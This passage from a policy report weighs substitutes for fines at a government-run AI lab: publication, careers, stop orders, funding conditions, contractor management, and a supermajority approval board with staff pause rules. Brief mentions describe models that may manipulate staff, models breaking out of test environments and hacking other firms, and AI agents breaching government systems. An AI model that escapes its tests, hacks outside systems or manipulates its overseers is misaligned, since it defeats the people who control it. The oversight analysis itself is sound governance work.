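The contractor could also earn extra years on its contract. Under the 2014 plan, it needed a rating of "Very Good" or better on four of the five objectives and no rating of "Satisfactory" or lower. According to a trade report reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, it missed that standard, and the NNSA also took back a one-year extension it had already earned. The contractor running the Livermore laboratory in California gained a year at the same time. Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015)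 reported that the Los Alamos contract would end on 1 October 2017. It actually ran for another year while the government held a competition, and a new consortium took over in November 2018.

Replacing the contractor that runs a government laboratory is the closest equivalent to bankruptcy. A threat to close Los Alamos would not be credible, but the government could credibly threaten to replace its operator. When it did so, most of the scientists stayed and the work continued under new management. The threat is still weaker than bankruptcy, because few organisations can run a plutonium laboratory. The University of California was a partner in both the consortium that lost the contract and the one that won it.

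### Small cuts and rewards for output

Critics of the fee system complain that cuts of this size almost never happen. In July 2012, three peace protesters broke into the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the building where the government stores weapons-grade uranium. The next financial year, the site's contractor had the lowest score of any weapons site but still earned $43.9 million of a possible $76.6 million in at-risk fee, according to *NNSA Releases Detailed FY 2013 Fee Info for Weapons Complex Sites* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014). POGO also objected that the NNSA had waived its own standards to grant contract extensions.

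Three of the five shares at Los Alamos rewarded output, and the department that judged the laboratory's safety was also the customer for its weapons work. The laboratory itself paused most operations at its main plutonium facility in June 2013, and many were still idle more than a year later. The NNSA still recorded that the laboratory had met all 127 of its main weapons milestones for 2014, including one that had depended on the plutonium facility and that the NNSA had renegotiated. A treasury cannot refund the time lost in a shutdown, but a customer can remove much of the pressure to fix the fault quickly by moving a deadline.

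There was a case for moving the deadline, because the managers had stopped work for safety and a contract should not punish them for that. This contract still did so in one respect, because the NNSA gave the pause as its reason for rating the laboratory's weapons work only "Very Good", though it called much of that work excellent. The contractor also got little visible credit for reporting its own waste violations, although the plan had promised to take self-reporting into account. Managers elsewhere in the weapons complex could reasonably have concluded that pausing work would always count against them, while continuing would do so only if a drum burst.

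## What could take the place of fines at a state AI lab

The government owns Los Alamos, but outsiders run it. A state AI lab could be set up the same way, or a government could buy stakes in existing AI companies. The United States has taken steps towards the first and is debating the second, but neither has yet produced a state AI lab.

### How near the case is

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to use AI for science across the Energy Department's laboratories, including Los Alamos. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that by the mission's first anniversary, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion,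 and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to their models and other help.

The programme is not a state AI lab because private firms supply the leading models, while the government supplies data, scientists and machines. That could change, since the department launched an open models initiative in August 2026 and already owns some of the world's largest computers. Money is the more immediate limit. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee has proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, and the laboratories are running on last year's funding levels until 11 December.

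Proposals for public ownership of AI companies go further, at least in theory. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on the biggest AI firms, equal to 50% of their stock, and put the shares into a public investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund would pay dividends and help finance housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A congressional report has since warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

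Trump has shown interest in something smaller than nationalisation. In June he told reporters that a partnership with the companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In an interview published on 1 October he ruled out nationalising the leading labs, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he replied "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing one.

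Supporters of public ownership want different things from it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes in companies because of the civic benefits. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants a full government takeover of AI companies because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that rich owners should not control.

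Adam Thierer opposes both what he calls "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and the "soft" kind, such as equity stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that general taxes and regulation would deal with the risks better. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for backing stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

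Two of the critics make points close to the argument about fines. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government owner would have incentives to keep the companies from ever failing, which is Kornai's soft budget constraint. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a government shareholder as insurance, partly against regulation. If he is right, they expect part ownership to make penalties less likely.

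Partial government ownership would weaken a fine less than full ownership would. Suppose a government owns half of a company and fines it 100 million. Private shareholders lose 50 million that nobody gives back, so they have the same reason as before to press the managers. The public fund loses the other 50 million, but the treasury receives 100 million, which leaves the government 50 million better off. However, the government may become reluctant to fine a company whose dividends it has promised to voters, or may rescue the company when it gets into trouble. Under full ownership, there are no private shareholders to press the managers, and all three premises apply.

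### What today's laws would do

The European Union's AI Act already sets fines for AI developers. Article 99 limits fines for banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3%. Article 101 sets the same €15 million or 3% limit for developers of general-purpose models, whom the European Commission supervises directly.

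A fine based on turnover has little force against a body with no sales. A company that sells €50 billion a year could be fined €3.5 billion for a banned practice. A state AI lab that spends €5 billion a year and sells nothing could be fined at most €35 million, or about two and a half days of its spending. The Act lets each country decide how far its regulators may fine public bodies, and many would not allow even that much. Regulators can still use warnings and other non-financial measures.

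Article 100 of the EU AI Act caps fines on the EU's own institutions at €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for other breaches. The regulator must consider the body's annual budget, which makes more sense than turnover for an organisation that sells nothing, but the cap leaves little room to scale the fine to that budget. The money goes into the EU's general budget, which funds most of the institutions. The fine must also not affect the body's "effective operation", so the law rules out a fine large enough to disrupt the body's work.

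The Act might not apply to a state AI lab at all. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. It also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and research on any model before its release. A lab that worked only for a defence ministry would face no fine, and a European version of the Genesis Mission probably wouldn't either. If a lab also released a system for civilian use, the Act would apply to that system.

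The United States has no comparable federal law, and the bills now before Congress target companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put an under secretary of commerce in charge of overseeing advanced AI. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One supporter, Scott Franklin, praised it for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's statement *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

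Two definitions in the July version would let most federal developers out:

- A "large frontier developer" needs both $1 billion of spending on AI development and more than $50 million of gross revenue over three years. A federal lab could spend $20 billion and never qualify, because it has no sales. It would then have no duty under the bill to publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor each year.
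- "Catastrophic risk", the danger the bill is meant to control, leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If no safety law binds a federal lab, a good deal of carelessness is lawful.

The revenue test was probably meant to spare start-ups. Congress could easily change it, but the under secretary could not, because the bill lets that official only raise the thresholds. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that each tier of developer carries the duties of the tiers below it, so a federal lab would have at most the lightest set of duties.

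It is less clear how well fines would work against a laboratory run by a contractor. A company or university that trained a model for the government would have plenty of revenue, and the government's payments might count towards the contractor's spending on AI. But a contractor that caused a disaster while following the department's instructions could argue that it was carrying out lawful federal activity.

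The SAFE AI Act, a newer proposal that exists only as an outline, would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement is about companies and does not mention government-run laboratories.

Rewriting the definitions would not be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the enforcer would be a Commerce Department official, who serves under the same president as the Energy Secretary. The Justice Department's view that one part of the executive branch cannot sue another would still be an obstacle, and a president who wanted the lab to hurry could tell the enforcer to leave it alone.

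### Three tests

A state AI lab would be harder to control than the dams, hospitals and reactors that regulators have struggled with, because much of its work would be secret and its government would probably believe it was racing another country. A substitute for fines has to affect the person who makes the decision, be something that someone would dare to impose, and keep working despite the secrecy and the race. The table gives rough judgements of the six substitutes that have been tried elsewhere.

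| Substitute | Reaches the decision-maker? | Would anyone dare impose it? | Survives secrecy and a race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes, if people he respects read it | Yes, if an outsider has the facts | Poorly |
| Careers | Yes | Only if his superiors want safety | Partly |
| Stop orders | Yes, strongly | Seldom | Secrecy yes, race doubtful |
| Approval before each step | Yes | Nobody has to act | Better than the rest |
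| Withheld money | Partly | Legislatures do it often | Partly |
| Contractor management | Yes, through the fee and the contract | Sometimes | Partly |

**Publication** influenced hospital managers and water utilities, but secrecy makes it less effective. The public cannot read a report on a classified model, and a regulator may not be able to either, as the ICO found when few of its staff had clearance to read the Afghan files. Rankings were also part of why publication worked for hospitals, and a single lab has no similar public bodies to be ranked against.

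A secret safety report might still have some effect if its readers were people with clearance whose opinion the lab's leaders value, such as members of a legislative committee. The lab could also publish figures that reveal little, such as how many safety tests were overdue or how many times staff had halted a training run. A rival would learn almost nothing from the number of overdue tests, but a journalist could still ask about it. Like a count of near misses, a count of halts could mislead, since a lab that stops often may be the more careful one.

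A director's **career** depends on what his superiors want. Suppose a safety test would take two months, and the delay would hurt his standing with a minister who wants results. If he rates that loss at 10 and losing his job at 40, he will run the test only if he thinks skipping it carries more than a 25% chance of dismissal. The English hospital ratings made the risk of dismissal high enough because the government wanted short waits and could count them. A minister who has promised to beat a rival country is unlikely to sack the director for going too fast.

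Dismissal may also frighten the lab's engineers less than it frightened hospital executives, since private AI companies would gladly hire many of them. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to dismissal than to publication, because a minister can read a classified report. A minister who wanted safety could judge the director on whether staff finished tests and repaired known faults on time.

A race matters most for **stop orders**, and it has two opposing effects. One is to make the threat of a stop much stronger. In the invented case, a four-month stop costs the managers 42 million, made up of 32 million of lost work and the 10 million safety measure that they still have to install before restarting. They therefore install it at the start if they think the chance of a stop is above 24%. In a race, a month might be worth 40 million to them instead of 8 million. A stop would then cost 170 million,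 and they would install the measure at the start if they thought the chance was above about 6%.

Ordering a state AI lab to stop work also delays the government that owns it, so officials who could give the order have a much stronger reason not to. If the lab's managers guess that the chance of a stop has fallen to 3%, they leave the safety measure out. Officials must also weigh a certain delay against a danger that experts dispute, which makes the order harder to defend than closing a reactor whose operators had been asleep. A stop works almost as well at a secret lab, but secrecy can keep the official who could order one from learning that there is a reason to.

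**Approval before each step** avoids some of this, because training does not begin until someone approves it. An AI project also has natural points for requiring approval, such as the start of a long training run or the day staff begin to use a new model in their own work. In a race, though, the head of government would be the one pressing for approval.

**Withholding money** has the advantage of being familiar to legislatures. Congress turned down the White House's request for Genesis without any scandal, for reasons unrelated to safety. It could also withhold money for safety reasons, by funding a lab's next large training run only if the lab first passes specified tests. Congress often holds back part of a defence programme's money until officials deliver a report or certificate, and committees with clearance can attach such conditions to secret programmes.

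Conditions on funding work only if the money is hard to replace. Genesis draws on many agencies and on companies that lend it computing power and models, so a project like it could rely on one partner if another withheld support. Conditions also work best when they apply to the decision to build a data centre, because once it is built, the government has already paid for the chips and another run costs much less.

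**Contractor management** would put a company with a profit at stake in charge of running the lab for the government. At Los Alamos, the Department of Energy cut the contractor's fee by $57 million and later replaced the contractor. An AI lab's likely contractors are the AI companies, and such a fee would be small to them. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier takes in more than $5 billion over three years, so a fee like the $63.4 million available at Los Alamos in 2014 would be less than 4% of its average annual revenue.

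Losing the contract might matter more to the contractor than a fine, since competitors would get the access to government data and machines that it lost. But the government would need another company to run the lab, and only a handful could. It would also have to be willing to replace a contractor it depended on for models its armed forces were already using. The Energy Department both judged the contractor's work at Los Alamos and was its customer, and it moved a weapons milestone when the plutonium facility stopped work.

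### A board that can refuse

The most detailed proposal for a state AI lab relies on approval before each step. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to reduce the danger if the US government brought the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking, into one project under its control. She takes no position on whether it should. Her proposal draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

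Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's permission to train a large model at a new scale of computing power or to use a new model in its own research. The board would vote before training, after the main stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the project wanted to give the model more access to data or systems. At each point, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. The project could not go ahead without a convincing safety case.

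These votes would need a supermajority, while a simple majority could settle reversible matters such as a new testing method. Suppose a board has five members and each has an even chance of approving a doubtful step, independently of the others. The board would approve the step half the time if it needed three votes, but only 19% of the time if it needed four. In practice the members would not be independent, because a president might choose most of them for their willingness to say yes.

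Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying how the United States appoints the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If approving a step also required four votes, no party could do it alone. She would not copy the board's powers, which let it make recommendations that the department must answer but can reject.

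Her pause rules let staff act first because they are likely to notice trouble before anyone else. Any member of a technical team who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted at once through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt would justify it to the project's internal auditors and risk team within about an hour. The board and a senior official would hear of any credible threat within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume training. The president could also order a halt.

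Toyota lets anyone on its production line stop the line in much the same way. The comparison is limited, because a stopped car line loses minutes, while a rival government would gladly pay someone to stop a training run. Because of this risk of sabotage, Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause. She prefers to let them stop the run themselves, with senior approval for anything beyond the first hour, because some dangers might do harm before anyone replied to a request. This partly addresses the fear of stopping, since an engineer has no minister to please and has made no promises to rivals or voters, though she could still lose her job.

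She therefore pairs the pause with protections for staff who dissent. Those who disagreed about safety could take their objection to a panel that has to resolve it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses such panels, made up of three reviewers, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. Someone else could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal.

Existing law gives whistleblowers uncertain protection. Contractors' employees can report "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but this is hard to prove about a model that has not yet done anything. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would make it less risky to admit a problem.

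### What would make the board's decisions stick

Even if a board has legal authority over the lab, there must be consequences when the lab ignores it. Congress could also exempt the lab from the board's authority, as it exempted the Tellico Dam after the Supreme Court ruled against the dam to protect the snail darter. In an AI race, it might do so within a week. The board's design can't prevent Congress from changing the law, but it can make it harder for a president or a director to get around the board without Congress.

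The board's obvious weak point is its members' job security. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency Hastings-Woodhouse offers as the closest analogy to her board. If a president can remove members who vote no, a supermajority requirement offers little protection, as does a limit on each party's seats once some seats are empty. The law could require a supermajority of all seats, including empty ones, so that dismissing a member would make approval harder.

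Congress could give the board's refusal force without any court by funding a training run only after the board had approved it. An official who went ahead without approval would then be spending money that Congress had not released, which is a crime under American law if done knowingly. Prosecutions are practically unknown, so the deterrent would mostly be that accountants and lawyers inside the project would refuse to sign off on the spending. This may be quite effective, since Parrillo found that officials and their lawyers usually comply out of concern for their standing among colleagues.

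The board would also need to see the evidence for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse would give it the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have. She would add an internal audit team and a separate risk team, with no role in managing the project, to estimate the danger before each step. Without these, the board would depend on what the lab chose to report, as the ICO depended on the Ministry of Defence.

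Someone will still need the power to overrule the board, if only because a war may make its caution more dangerous than the model. One approach would be to borrow from Britain's system of accounting officers. Only the president could override a refusal, and only in a signed order stating the board's objection, with a copy to the committees of Congress that handle secrets. A president who was sure of the case would still sign, but one who was less sure might prefer that the project wait a month.

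The most serious problem is that the board may have nothing it can honestly approve. American reactor designers must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody has an equivalent method for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that full safety cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that pauses are probably necessary and that her rules would delay the project.

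Presidents tend to replace a board that keeps refusing permission while a rival advances. The board would last longer if it could sometimes approve part of what the lab wants, perhaps a smaller model or research use of a new one on an isolated network, and refuse the rest. The Washington rail regulator did something similar when it let part of a fleet return to service under inspection.

### Why a private lab might be worse

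So far, this report has compared a state AI lab with an idealised firm that is deterred by fines. Real AI companies may be further from that ideal than the bank in the first section. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that competition is likely to undermine the limits companies set for themselves. Her example is Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less careful competitor was outpacing it. A single government project could apply one set of limits without fearing that the least careful company would win.

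Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complains that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms.

The fines in the FRONTIER Act's European counterpart may look small to a company that believes the next model will decide whether it leads the industry. Even 7% of a year's turnover can seem worth paying.

The soft budget that weakens fines also gives a state lab one advantage over a private one, because it makes a long pause easier to bear. A private lab that pauses for six months still has to pay for its chips and keep its investors, and it may lose its customers for good. A state lab can wait as long as the treasury keeps paying. The Tennessee Valley Authority could afford to keep reactors closed for years, which few private owners could have done.

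However, governments also race each other, and a national project would replace commercial rivals with foreign ones. It would also remove a safeguard of private ownership, the separation between a lab and the government that can penalize it. In the same October interview, Trump warned that AI companies whose agents breached government systems could face penalties "not going to be acceptable to them". He would not have that separation from a lab his own government owned. Even with private companies the separation can be weak, since he also opposed AI regulation, arguing that it could put them out of business.

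Which arrangement is worse probably depends on how strongly each lab believes it is behind. A company can see roughly how good its competitors' products are, because they are on sale. A state lab would rely on intelligence about a secret foreign project, and the people best able to interpret it would want a larger budget and fewer delays. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them rush. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore have a separate body track rivals, so that the people building the AI could not use their own estimates to justify hurrying.
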